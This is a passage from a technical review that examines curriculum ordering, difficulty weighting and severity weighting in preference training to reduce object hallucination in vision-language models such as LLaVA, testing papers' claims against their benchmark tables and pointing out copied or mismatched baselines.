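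Under this formula, a very unlikely token can also add less to the score than a likely one. The term $-p\log p$ is largest at $p\approx0.37$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.05, while one at 0.9 adds 0.09. If training followed this formula, ordering pairs from easy to hard would largely have meant ordering them from short to long. The code may differ from the formula, though. Jiang and colleagues also describe the $p_i$ as a distribution over predicted answers, and if the $p_i$ are the probabilities of alternative answers, the sum is an ordinary entropy.

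Even semantic entropy proper would be an imperfect measure of how hard a pair is. If a model invents the same fork in all ten answers, the entropy is zero and the example counts as easy, even though training has to reverse a confident mistake. The score also doesn't depend on the altered image, so an example with barely visible noise can get the same score as one with a ruined key region.

### Sorted against unsorted training

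Jiang and colleagues compared their order with training on all the data at once, using LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object (%) | Invented objects (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 13.4 | 6.6 | 2.69 | 49 |
| All data at once | 16.0 | 8.0 | 2.53 | 53 |

Sorted training did better on all four measures, but the differences are small. With 300 independent responses, the standard error of the 2.6-point difference in the first column is about 2.9 points, and the two hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench differ by about four questions. Unsorted training achieved 37.6 points of MFPO's 40.2-point improvement over the base model.

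Jiang and colleagues also found that the training loss fell steadily through the three stages, fastest in the easy one, and fluctuated less than in unsorted training. This is weaker evidence that sorting helps than it seems, because a batch of similar examples should produce a smoother curve than a mixed batch, whether or not the model learns more from it.

The comparison also lacks controls to show whether the order itself helps. One control would keep the three stages and the number of training steps but assign examples to the stages at random. Another would reverse the order. Without these controls, any benefit could come from dividing training into stages.

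### Sorting with an updated reference model

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran versions of both controls in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*. Their method, SCPO, trains on about 21,000 pairs from four sources: the RLHF-V corrections, the minimal contrasts of MVC, a collection of human-guided image edits, and Winoground, a test of whether models notice changes such as "the cat is behind the box" becoming "the box is behind the cat". GPT-5 wrote questions and answers for the image pairs that had none. The loss combines the text and image reward losses with the symmetric loss from S-VCO, which is given a small weight.

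The difficulty score adds three quantities, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

$$\text{Difficulty}=z_{\bar H}+z_{\text{CLIP}}+z_{\text{OT}}$$

- $\bar H$ is the model's uncertainty when it has to choose between two answers, averaged over the two images. For a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy peaks at 0.69 when $p=0.5$. Answer length does not directly inflate this score.
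- The CLIP term is the cosine similarity between the two images. Similar images count as harder.
- The last term, the optimal transport distance, is the lowest total cost of matching the patches of one image to those of the other, based on their DINOv2 features and positions. A larger distance counts as harder.

The last two terms often conflict, because similar images tend to have similar patches. Li and colleagues want pairs that have similar CLIP embeddings but differ in visual detail, which makes sense for LLaVA because it uses CLIP to encode images. But the transport distance, like MVC's DINOv2 filter, ranks an edit that changes only one small detail below one that also changes the background.

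At the end of each stage, SCPO replaces the reference model with the current model, as IRIS does between rounds. Li and colleagues show what this would do if each stage reached its exact optimum. With $r_t$ for the reward in stage $t$, the model after $N$ stages is

$$\pi_N\propto\pi_0\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t\Big)$$

They take this as support for staged training. But the formula depends only on the sum of the rewards, so in this idealized case, training from hard to easy would produce exactly the same model. Any advantage of the easy-to-hard order must come from stages that stop short of the optimum, as real ones do. Updates also weaken the pull towards the original model, since under the formula three stages with the same reward have the same effect as one stage with a third of the $\beta$.

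Li and colleagues tested sorting and updating separately on LLaVA-1.6-7B. The figures are percentages:

| Order | Reference model | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.0 | 43 |
| Unsorted | fixed | 9.0 | 41.7 |
| Unsorted | updated | 9.0 | 39.6 |
| Easy to hard | fixed | 9.7 | 37.5 |
| Easy to hard | updated | 7.0 | 32.3 |

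Sorting the pairs from easy to hard did not reduce invented objects on Object HalBench when the reference model was fixed. When the reference model was updated, six fewer of the 300 answers contained invented objects, a difference of about one standard error. The results on MMHal-Bench are more encouraging. Sorting led to four fewer hallucinated answers out of 96 with a fixed reference model and seven fewer with an updated one.

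Reversing the order had a larger effect. The Object HalBench figure rose from 10.0% after the hard stage to 11.3% after the medium stage and 12.3% after the easy stage, which is no better than the untrained model. The final figure is 5.3 points worse than with the easy-to-hard order, a gap more than twice its standard error. The evidence that the reversed order does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the easy-to-hard order beats no order.

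However, the stages differ in the source of their pairs as well as in difficulty. The 5,000 easy pairs come mainly from RLHF-V, so reversing the stages also moves the human corrections from the beginning to the end. The result could mean that a model should learn from human corrections before it learns from contrasting images. Sorting pairs from a single source by difficulty would distinguish between the two explanations.

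Li and colleagues also cite the improvement from stage to stage as evidence for training in this order. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the Object HalBench figure fell from 54.7% to 27.7% after the first stage, 25.3% after the second and 20.3% after the third, while coverage on AMBER rose from 50.1% to 53.6%. But each stage adds thousands of new pairs, which could help in any order. The 13B model also didn't improve steadily, as its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 49% after the easy stage, 39% after the medium one and 46% after the hard one.

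The researchers chose the size of the medium stage by testing seven sizes on AMBER, which is also one of their final benchmarks. The seven runs produced only three different hallucination rates (33.6%, 36.4% and 38.1%), and runs with the same rate also have the same cognition score. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match this often, so the table may contain errors.

### Weighting easy pairs differently

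In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) keep all pairs together and weight them by difficulty. They argue that DPO fits easy pairs too closely and learns too little from hard ones. To show this, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of a large preference set and tracked its rewards on the remaining 10%. The reward gap between chosen and rejected answers grew faster for easy pairs. But easy pairs should show larger gaps even when a model learns well, so this does not establish overfitting. The drop in general ability after DPO is more worrying. Accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%.

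DA-DPO estimates difficulty from two gaps between the chosen and the dispreferred answer. The first is the difference in their CLIP similarity to the image. The second is the difference in their log-probabilities under LLaVA-1.5-7B. A large positive gap means that an existing model already favours the chosen answer, so the pair is easy. After converting each gap to a number between 0 and 1, $\hat c$ for CLIP and $\hat m$ for LLaVA, the method computes

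$$\hat\beta=1+w\,\hat c+(1-w)\,\hat m,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)]\big)$$

The weight $w$ is larger if CLIP identifies the chosen answer more reliably than LLaVA does. The multiplier $\hat\beta$ ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but that is only true later in training. If $u$ is the current reward gap, the strength of the push is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta u)$. For an easy pair with $\hat\beta=1.9$ and a hard pair with $\hat\beta=1.1$, it develops as follows:

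| Reward gap $u$ | Push on the easy pair | Push on the hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The easy pair has more influence at first and loses it sooner. DA-DPO therefore acts somewhat like easy-to-hard training, without sorting anything.

The multiplier also raises $\beta$ overall, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This complicates the main comparison, which sets DA-DPO with $\beta=0.2$ against a DPO model that another team had released, with $\beta=0.1$. A further set of runs varies $\beta$ for both methods. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percentages, including accuracy on GQA and on SeedBench, a broad multiple-choice test:

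| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | GQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 30.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.3$ | 29.4 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.3, roughly DA-DPO's average, gives plain DPO most of DA-DPO's improvement on AMBER and GQA. DA-DPO's remaining advantage on Object HalBench is 5.6 points, about 1.4 standard errors. DA-DPO also leads by ten points on SeedBench, which has about 14,000 questions, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap. But DPO's SeedBench scores vary erratically with $\beta$, so repeated runs would be useful.

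Discarding easy pairs worked less well than reweighting them. Removing the easiest 10% of pairs lowered the Object HalBench figure from DPO's 43.3% to 39.0%, and removing 25% lowered it to 38.3%, but removing half lowered it only to 42.7%. SeedBench accuracy dropped to between 50% and 52% in all three cases, so the model evidently learns something it needs from easy pairs.

Qiu and colleagues also trained separate models on each quarter of the data, which tests directly whether hard pairs teach more. The answer depends on who judges the difficulty:

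| Quarter of the data | Object HalBench, sorted by CLIP | Object HalBench, sorted by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Second | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Third | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Easiest | 52.7 | 46.3 |

Pairs that CLIP ranked as hard were clearly more useful on this benchmark, though the AMBER hallucination rate hardly differed between the quarters of CLIP's ranking. LLaVA's ranking shows no such trend, perhaps partly because LLaVA identified the chosen answer in only 50.5% of caption pairs, no better than chance. Its score also sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so answer length distorts it, as it does MFPO's formula. If the chosen answer has ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the gap shrinks by 3.6 even when those tokens are correct.

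### Weighting errors by severity

Other methods use how serious the error in the dispreferred answer is. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues use GPT-4V to find and correct the errors in a model's description, then ask the model whether each faulty sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognizes the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still does not. The score rises by half for each additional type of error in the sentence, and by a fifth if an object is wrong.

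A sentence with a fork that the model refuses to give up thus scores $1.5\times1.2=1.8$, and one with a wrong colour that it recognizes at once scores 0.5. If the sentences have 12 and 8 tokens, the average weighted by length is $s=1.28$. The loss multiplies the dispreferred answer's reward by this number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{severity}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-s\,\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training, the push against the dispreferred answer is 0.64 instead of 0.5, while the push towards the chosen answer stays at 0.5. ACPO does the opposite to remedy falling rewards. The partition function also no longer cancels unless $s=1$, even though both answers belong to the same image.

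Xu and colleagues added this weighting to DPO without changing the data. The hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMHal-Bench fell from 49% to 44%, a difference of about five questions, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 5.6% to 4.5%. When they also applied a factor of $s$ to the encoder's output for the image regions mentioned in the corrected sentences, the two rates fell to 41% and 4.1%. These reductions are small compared with that from ordinary DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen images, which had already cut the caption rate from 47.3% to 6.1%. Xu and colleagues do not report coverage.

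In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) found no benefit from a loss of the same form that used severity scores from an existing data set. After training on the same 8,386 pairs, 37.7% of answers on Object HalBench contained an invented object with DPO and 38.0% with the weighted version. The hallucination rates on AMBER were 25.2% and 25.1%.

They also tried severity as a margin, so that worse errors require a wider gap between the answers. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two log-ratios and $S$ for severity on a scale from 0 to 3, the loss is

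$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta-0.5\,S/3]\big)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, even the most severe error shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by only 0.05. The initial gradient is less than 2% larger for a major error than for a minor one, so the margin could hardly have mattered. Two versions with this loss reached 36.0% and 40.3% on Object HalBench, one slightly better than DPO and one slightly worse. Both also used pairs that other models had checked and partly repaired, and Alqahtani and colleagues caution that their experiments do not isolate the effect of any single change.

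### Which pairs count as difficult

The methods disagree most about confident mistakes. Suppose the model is almost certain that there is a fork on the broccoli plate:

| Method | What raises the score | The confidently invented fork | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFPO | uncertainty about the answer | easy | order |
| SCPO | uncertainty between two answers, similar images, different details | easy, on the uncertainty term | order |
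| DA-DPO | weak or mistaken preference for the chosen answer | hard, on LLaVA's term | weight |
| Xu and colleagues | errors the model fails to recognize, several types of error | severe | weight |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | seriousness of the error for the scene | depends on its importance | weight or margin |

DA-DPO's definition of difficulty is the closest to what a model has to learn from a preference loss, because it is based on the gap between the two answers. But it also rates mislabelled pairs as hard, since a good model should favour the answer wrongly marked as worse. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these pairs are why the hardest quarter was not consistently the most useful. Sorting pairs from easy to hard has the same problem if the score rates mislabelled pairs as hard, because the model then trains on them last.

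None of these papers compares ordering with weighting on the same data. The evidence is slightly stronger for DA-DPO's weighting than for ordering, because DA-DPO did better than DPO on Object HalBench at all four values of $\beta$ tested and preserved more general ability. Severity weighting helped modestly in one case and showed no clear effect in another. MFPO and SCPO both report gains from ordering of about one standard error on Object HalBench, but SCPO's gain appeared only when the reference model changed between stages.

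## Aligned 7B models compared with larger models

The boldest claim for MFPO is that it makes 7B models at least as trustworthy as 13B, 34B and larger ones. Jiang and colleagues base this claim on eight measures from three benchmarks. The table gives their results as percentages, except for the MMHal-Bench score. Higher is better for that score and for coverage, and lower is better for the other measures.

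| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B + MFPO | LLaVA-1.6-7B + MFPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B + MFPO | MiniGemini-34B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.07 | 2.69 | 2.89 | 2.42 | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.49 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 59 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 42 | 38 | 28 |
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 53.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
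| Object HalBench, invented objects | 25.2 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| AMBER, invented objects | 7.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 | – | 4.6 |
| AMBER coverage | 51.0 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 | – | 67.1 |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 36.4 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 36.4 | 19.4 | – | 30.7 |
| AMBER cognition | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 | – | 2.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V date from 2023, and LLaVA-1.6 and MiniGemini-34B from 2024, so the claim is about the larger models of that period.

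### Results against each larger model

With MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B beats the original LLaVA-1.5-13B on all eight measures. The lead is very large on Object HalBench but is only about four questions on the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate. However, only the 7B model in this comparison has had preference training. When both have had it, the 13B model is ahead on all eight measures.

The claim about 34B models depends on one model and two benchmarks. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B with MFPO has a faulty-answer rate 1.1 points lower than MiniGemini-34B's, a difference of about three answers in 300. On MMHal-Bench it trails by 11 points, or about ten questions in 96. LLaVA-1.6-7B with MFPO leads by more on Object HalBench but also trails on MMHal-Bench.

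GPT-4V is the only model in the comparison that might be larger than 34B, and OpenAI has not published its size. LLaVA-1.5-7B with MFPO beats it on five of the eight measures, as Jiang and colleagues say, but most of these wins are narrow. On Object HalBench, its 13.4% and GPT-4V's 13.6% differ by less than one answer. Its clearest win is on AMBER's hallucination rate, where it leads by 8.2 points, or about four standard errors. GPT-4V's advantages are larger. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is 21 points lower, its score there is 0.8 higher, and it mentions 67.1% of the objects in AMBER's images, compared with 55.7% for the 7B model.

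The 7B model's improvement on MMHal-Bench is also uneven. Just over half of the gain comes from the twelve questions with a false premise. Its counting score stayed at 2.25 and its comparison score fell from 2.58 to 2.42, although Jiang and colleagues describe the improvement as universal.

They also write that LLaVA-1.5-13B with MFPO improves on GPT-4V by 40% on Object HalBench. This roughly fits the share of mentioned objects that are invented, which is 37% lower (4.6% against 7.3%), but the share of answers with an invented object is only 16% lower (11.4% against 13.6%).

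### Errors and coverage together

GPT-4V has a higher hallucination rate on AMBER partly because its descriptions are longer. In the AMBER paper, Wang and colleagues cut models' answers off at different lengths and found that coverage and hallucination both rose with answer length. Invented objects were also more common in the middle and later parts of answers. Cutting GPT-4V's descriptions down to 55.7% coverage would therefore lower its hallucination rate, perhaps below the 7B model's.

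A rough calculation puts the models on a common scale. Let $C$ be coverage and $h$ the share of mentioned objects that are invented. For every real object in the images, a model then mentions about $C$ real objects and

$$I=C\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

invented ones. This treats averages over images as totals, so the results are only approximate. Per 100 real objects, they are:

| Model | Real objects mentioned | Invented objects |
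|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B + MFPO | 55.7 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B + MFPO | 56.1 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 61.7 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B + MFPO | 58.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4V | 67.1 | 3.2 |

MFPO clearly improves LLaVA-1.5-7B. The trained model names more real objects than the original and invents just over half as many. GPT-4V mentions about eleven more real objects than the trained model and less than one more invented object. It may well be the better choice for someone who needs a complete description, though the 7B model may be preferable if any invented object would be a serious problem.

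### Where the baselines come from

The GPT-4V results in the MFPO table were probably taken from earlier work. All eight match figures already published in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), and the four AMBER figures go back to the 2023 AMBER paper. Such borrowing is common. The mDPO paper includes the same eight figures but labels them "not directly comparable", which the MFPO table does not.

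The MFPO and mDPO papers both give LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B the same AMBER results (7.8, 51.0, 36.4 and 4.2). But the AMBER paper reports these figures only for the 7B model, and gives 7.0, 51.8, 33.1 and 3.3 for the 13B model. Xiao and colleagues printed the 7B figures in a row labelled only "LLaVA-1.5", next to Object HalBench results of 46.3% and 22.6%. The mDPO paper then cited that row as the 13B model's, and the MFPO paper has the same numbers.

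With the correct baseline, MFPO lowers the 13B model's hallucination rate on AMBER by 13.7 points instead of 17.0. LLaVA-1.5-7B with MFPO still beats the original 13B model. But the error makes the original 7B and 13B models look equally prone to hallucination on AMBER, which hides the effect of size.

In separate figures from *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the larger model also does better, with a hallucination rate on AMBER of 31.8%, compared with 34.7% for the 7B model.

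The Object HalBench baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B varies between papers. The MFPO paper reports that 25.2% of the objects the model mentions are invented, whereas the mDPO team, Wang and colleagues, measured 15.9%, and Yu, Xu and colleagues list 16.0%. The three papers' figures for the share of answers with an invented object are much closer (53.6%, 54.7% and 55.0%). The most likely explanation is that the papers count objects in two different ways.

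When Jiang and colleagues ran mDPO themselves, 29.3% of its answers and 9.2% of its objects were wrong. The ratio between these figures is closer to the one in the mDPO team's own results. If they counted MFPO's objects in the same way, MFPO reduced invented objects by about 9 points, not the reported 18.6. MFPO's 37% advantage over GPT-4V would also be doubtful, since GPT-4V's 7.3% may have been counted the other way.

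There are also smaller errors in the MFPO table. It lists Qwen-VL-Chat among models with at least 13 billion parameters, but according to the AMBER paper, Qwen-VL's language model has 7 billion. It also gives HALVA, a method that trains on answers with altered phrases, a 53.0% share of invented objects on Object HalBench, while Yu, Xu and colleagues list 11.7%. HALVA's coverage on AMBER is also 53.0%, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

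Baselines vary just as much in later papers. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AMBER hallucination rate of 47.7% for LLaVA-1.5, while the MFPO paper reports 36.4%. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses the name Object HalBench for a different test, with 500 images and one prompt.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHal-Bench score from 2.23 to 2.69, the same final score as MFPO, which starts from a baseline of 2.07. It reports a baseline hallucination rate of 65.3%, while the mDPO paper cites 54% for the same model. This 11-point gap is as large as MFPO's improvement on this measure, so comparing hallucination rates across papers can easily mislead.

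### HSA-DPO and the claim to the best results

Jiang and colleagues say that LLaVA-1.5-13B with MFPO set new records on Object HalBench and AMBER. Their table omits Xiao and colleagues' HSA-DPO, which had already achieved lower error rates on both benchmarks. The mDPO paper's table includes HSA-DPO.

HSA-DPO trains on pairs of text answers and does not alter the images. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first check a model's answers sentence by sentence and record the type and severity of each error, from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an error that changes the whole scene. A smaller model learns to make the same judgements, which makes it practical to check many more answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B then uses the detected errors to rewrite the faulty answers. In each pair, the rewritten answer is preferred and the original is dispreferred.

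Like the loss of Xu, Zhu and colleagues, this loss weights the dispreferred answer by the severity of its errors. The factor $S$ is the average severity over all the answer's sentences, with correct sentences counted as zero. An answer with one major error (severity 3) in five sentences has $S=3/5=0.6$, so it is penalized less than in ordinary DPO, where the factor is 1. The weighting makes severe errors count for more than minor ones, but it also makes many faulty answers count for less than they would without it.

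The results for LLaVA-1.5 are as follows, with LLaVA-1.5-13B after MFPO for comparison:

| Measure | DPO on the same text pairs | HSA-DPO | MFPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 6.7 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| AMBER, invented objects | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 15.5 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| AMBER coverage | 47.8 | 47.3 | 56.1 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 50 | 48 | 42 |

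(The mDPO paper gives 5.2 instead of 5.3.) The text pairs account for almost all of the improvement. Ordinary DPO on them reduced faulty answers on Object HalBench to 6.7%, and the severity weighting removed only about four more in 300. How the pairs are made matters much more than the weighting. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without the detected errors, 42.1% were faulty. Pairs based on GPT-4V's less detailed feedback gave 17.0%, with a higher coverage of 53.6%.

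HSA-DPO therefore makes fewer errors but describes less. By the calculation above, it mentions about 47 real and 1.0 invented objects per 100, compared with 56 and 2.0 for the 13B model with MFPO. MFPO arguably balances coverage and accuracy better, and it also does better on MMHal-Bench. However, MFPO does not have the lowest error rates, and a model can evidently reach very low ones without an image reward loss.

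### Whether alignment beats size

Preference training reduces object hallucination far more than moving from a 7B to a 13B model does. Before preference training, LLaVA-1.5 13B's rate of faulty answers on Object HalBench is only 3.0 points lower than the 7B model's in the table of Yu, Xu and colleagues. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering* finds a difference of 6.0 points between the two sizes on its version of CHAIR. MFPO lowers the 7B model's hallucination rate by 40.2 points.

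Size has a small effect partly because "7B" and "13B" refer only to the language model. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 use the same vision encoder, with about 0.4 billion parameters, so the larger one gets no better information about the image. AMBER also compares two sizes of MiniGPT-4. Invented objects made up a slightly higher share of the objects the larger version mentioned (14.3% against 13.6%), but they appeared in fewer of its answers (60.3% against 65.3%). AMBER finds no consistent effect of size and suggests that the vision encoder or its connection to the language model may matter more.

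The results differ on MMHal-Bench, where Yu, Xu and colleagues report hallucination rates of 52% for the original 13B model and 61% for the original 7B model. This nine-point gap is about as large as MFPO's ten-point improvement to the 7B model. Size may matter more on this benchmark because many of its questions ask for more than a list of objects.

A small model can hallucinate fewer objects than a larger one without matching its general ability, which also depends on size. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which introduces SENTINEL, reports MM-Vet scores of 31.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 36.0 for the 13B version. SENTINEL raised the 7B model's score by 1.6 points, the largest gain among the methods compared, but left it 3.4 points below the original 13B model.

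### Whether size still helps after alignment

Several methods have results for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench answers that mention an invented object, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. The figures for MFPO and LPOI come from their own papers, and the rest come from Yu, Xu and colleagues.

| Training | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B | MMHal-Bench, 7B | MMHal-Bench, 13B |
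|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.0 | 52.0 | 61 | 52 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 51.3 | 47.3 | 68 | 57 |
| HALVA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 | 45 |
| LPOI | 24.3 | 24.3 | 59 | 57 |
| OPA-DPO | 14.0 | 16.0 | 45 | 39 |
| MFPO | 13.4 | 11.4 | 49 | 42 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 12.3 | 11.3 | 30 | 25 |

(OPA-DPO is the method of Yang, Luo and colleagues.)

After preference training, the larger model does better on Object HalBench with three methods, worse with two and equally well with one. Results also differ between IRIS, where the 7B model had the lower hallucination rate, and HII-DPO, where the 13B model did. Any remaining effect of size on this benchmark is small compared with the differences between methods.

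On MMHal-Bench, the larger model has the lower rate in every row. Few of these gaps would be convincing alone, because the standard error of a difference on 96 questions is about seven points. The rows are also not fully independent, since most start from the same two models. Still, their agreement makes it likely that size keeps helping on this broader set of questions. MFPO's results fit this pattern, with a seven-point gap between the two sizes after training.

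The method of Yu, Xu and colleagues comes closest to GPT-4V on MMHal-Bench, and it uses only text pairs. In its second round, the model being trained generates five answers to each question, and a classifier built on Qwen2-VL-7B compares each one with the correct answer to label it as hallucinated or not. The answers least and most likely to be hallucinated form the pair. The method skips questions whose five answers all get the same label, so the chosen answer should always be free of hallucination.

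The resulting 7B model has a hallucination rate of 30% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 28% for GPT-4V, and a lower rate than GPT-4V on AMBER (13.6% against 30.7%). But its coverage on AMBER is 48.6%, almost 19 points below GPT-4V's. These results support only the claim that a 7B model can make as few errors as GPT-4V if it describes less of the image.

### Whether a newer base model helps more

Before preference training, LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 16.4% on Object HalBench, according to Jiang and colleagues. Switching from LLaVA-1.5 to the newer model therefore reduced hallucination on this benchmark nearly as much as applying MFPO to the older one. On AMBER, however, the newer model hallucinated more. The original LLaVA-1.6-7B invented an object in 50.2% of its answers, compared with 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, though its coverage was 10.7 points higher.

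After MFPO, the newer 7B model performs about as well as the older 13B model. It is slightly ahead on five of the eight measures, including AMBER coverage (58.8% against 56.1%), and slightly behind on the other three, including both MMHal-Bench measures. In this one comparison, a newer base helped about as much as a language model nearly twice the size. MFPO lowered the newer model's coverage by 2.9 points, whereas it raised LLaVA-1.5's.

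More recent models of similar size continue the trend towards fuller descriptions. *SAVAA* (2026) reports coverage of 73.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (also called LLaVA-1.6-7B). The share of invented objects is nearly the same, at 7.7% and 7.8%, but more of Qwen3-VL's answers contain at least one (59.2% against 49.2%). A newer base model therefore mainly improves how much a model recognizes, and it can score worse on a measure that counts any answer with an error as a failure.

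### MFPO and mDPO on the same data

Jiang and colleagues compared MFPO and mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B using two sets of text pairs, the RLHF-V corrections and the Silkie data:

| Method and data | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | Object HalBench, invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, RLHF-V | 2.42 | 56 | 29.3 | 9.2 |
| MFPO, RLHF-V | 2.69 | 49 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
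| mDPO, Silkie | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 9.8 |
| MFPO, Silkie | 2.67 | 46 | 14.7 | 7.1 |

This comparison is better evidence for MFPO than one with GPT-4V, because the model and the text pairs are the same. MFPO cut the share of faulty answers by more than half on both data sets, and its results hardly differed between them. However, the mDPO results on Silkie match those in the mDPO paper, so only the RLHF-V comparison seems to include a new run of mDPO. The methods also differ in how they alter images and in their order of training, and MFPO reached 21.9% even without an image reward loss.

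On Object HalBench, with the RLHF-V data, MFPO's share of faulty answers is 54% lower than mDPO's, but its share of invented objects is only 28% lower. MFPO's descriptions may mention fewer objects, which would give each description fewer chances to contain an error, or the errors may be concentrated in fewer answers. Object HalBench doesn't measure coverage, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

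### A 3B model that matches larger ones

The mDPO paper makes a similar claim about size. It describes Bunny-v1.0-3B, trained with mDPO on 10,000 pairs, as comparable to the stronger 7B model Qwen-VL-Chat trained with DPO on 80,000 pairs. The two are almost equal on MMHal-Bench, where Bunny scores 2.96 with a hallucination rate of 42% and Qwen-VL-Chat scores 3.01 with a rate of 41%. Human experts also judged Bunny's answers after mDPO to be as good as or better than its answers after plain DPO on 89% of the questions.

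When both are trained with mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs, Bunny also beats LLaVA-1.5-7B on both MMHal-Bench measures and both Object HalBench measures, despite being less than half its size. But Bunny has a different vision encoder and learned from 2 million image-text pairs before its instruction tuning, compared with LLaVA's 558,000. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of base model matters than that model size is unimportant.

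Bunny's lower hallucination rate came with lower coverage, which fell from 75.6% to 67.4% on AMBER. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor given the improvement in quality. By the calculation above, invented objects fell from about 8.2 to 3.5 per 100 real objects, while real objects mentioned fell by 8.2. The model thus stopped mentioning nearly two real objects for each invented one it dropped. It still covers as much as GPT-4V (67.1%) and has a similar share of invented objects (4.9% against 4.6%). On AMBER, its balance of coverage and hallucination is therefore closer to GPT-4V's than that of LLaVA-1.5-7B with MFPO.

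### An experiment that would settle the claim

A fair test would use one model family in at least three sizes, such as 7B, 13B and 34B, with the same vision encoder and earlier training data. Researchers would train every size with MFPO on the same pairs and keep a copy of each without this training for comparison. They would also train each size on the text pairs alone to see how much the altered images contribute. Each setup would need several random seeds and equally thorough tuning, since the best learning rate for a small model may be poor for a large one.

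Training both models on the same pairs may favour the one that wrote the answers, because text that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another. Building the pairs from human corrections of a third model's answers would avoid favouring either model. In a second version of the experiment, each model could write its own pairs, which would test the whole method at each size instead of only the loss.

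Every model would then write long descriptions of the same new images. Researchers could cut these off at successive sentences, as the AMBER team did, then plot the number of invented objects against coverage and compare the models at equal coverage. They could also compare them at equal length, in case one model names more objects in fewer words. If the 7B model with MFPO invented no more objects than the original 34B model at every level of coverage, alignment would have at least made up for the smaller size on this task. If it also matched the 34B model with MFPO, size would make no difference on this task once both models were aligned. Training a newer 7B model from outside the family in the same way would show how much the choice of base model contributes.

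The test would also need more questions like those in MMHal-Bench, where the larger models still lead. With about 800 questions and hallucination rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 2.5 points, compared with seven now.

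## Results on newer models and broader tests

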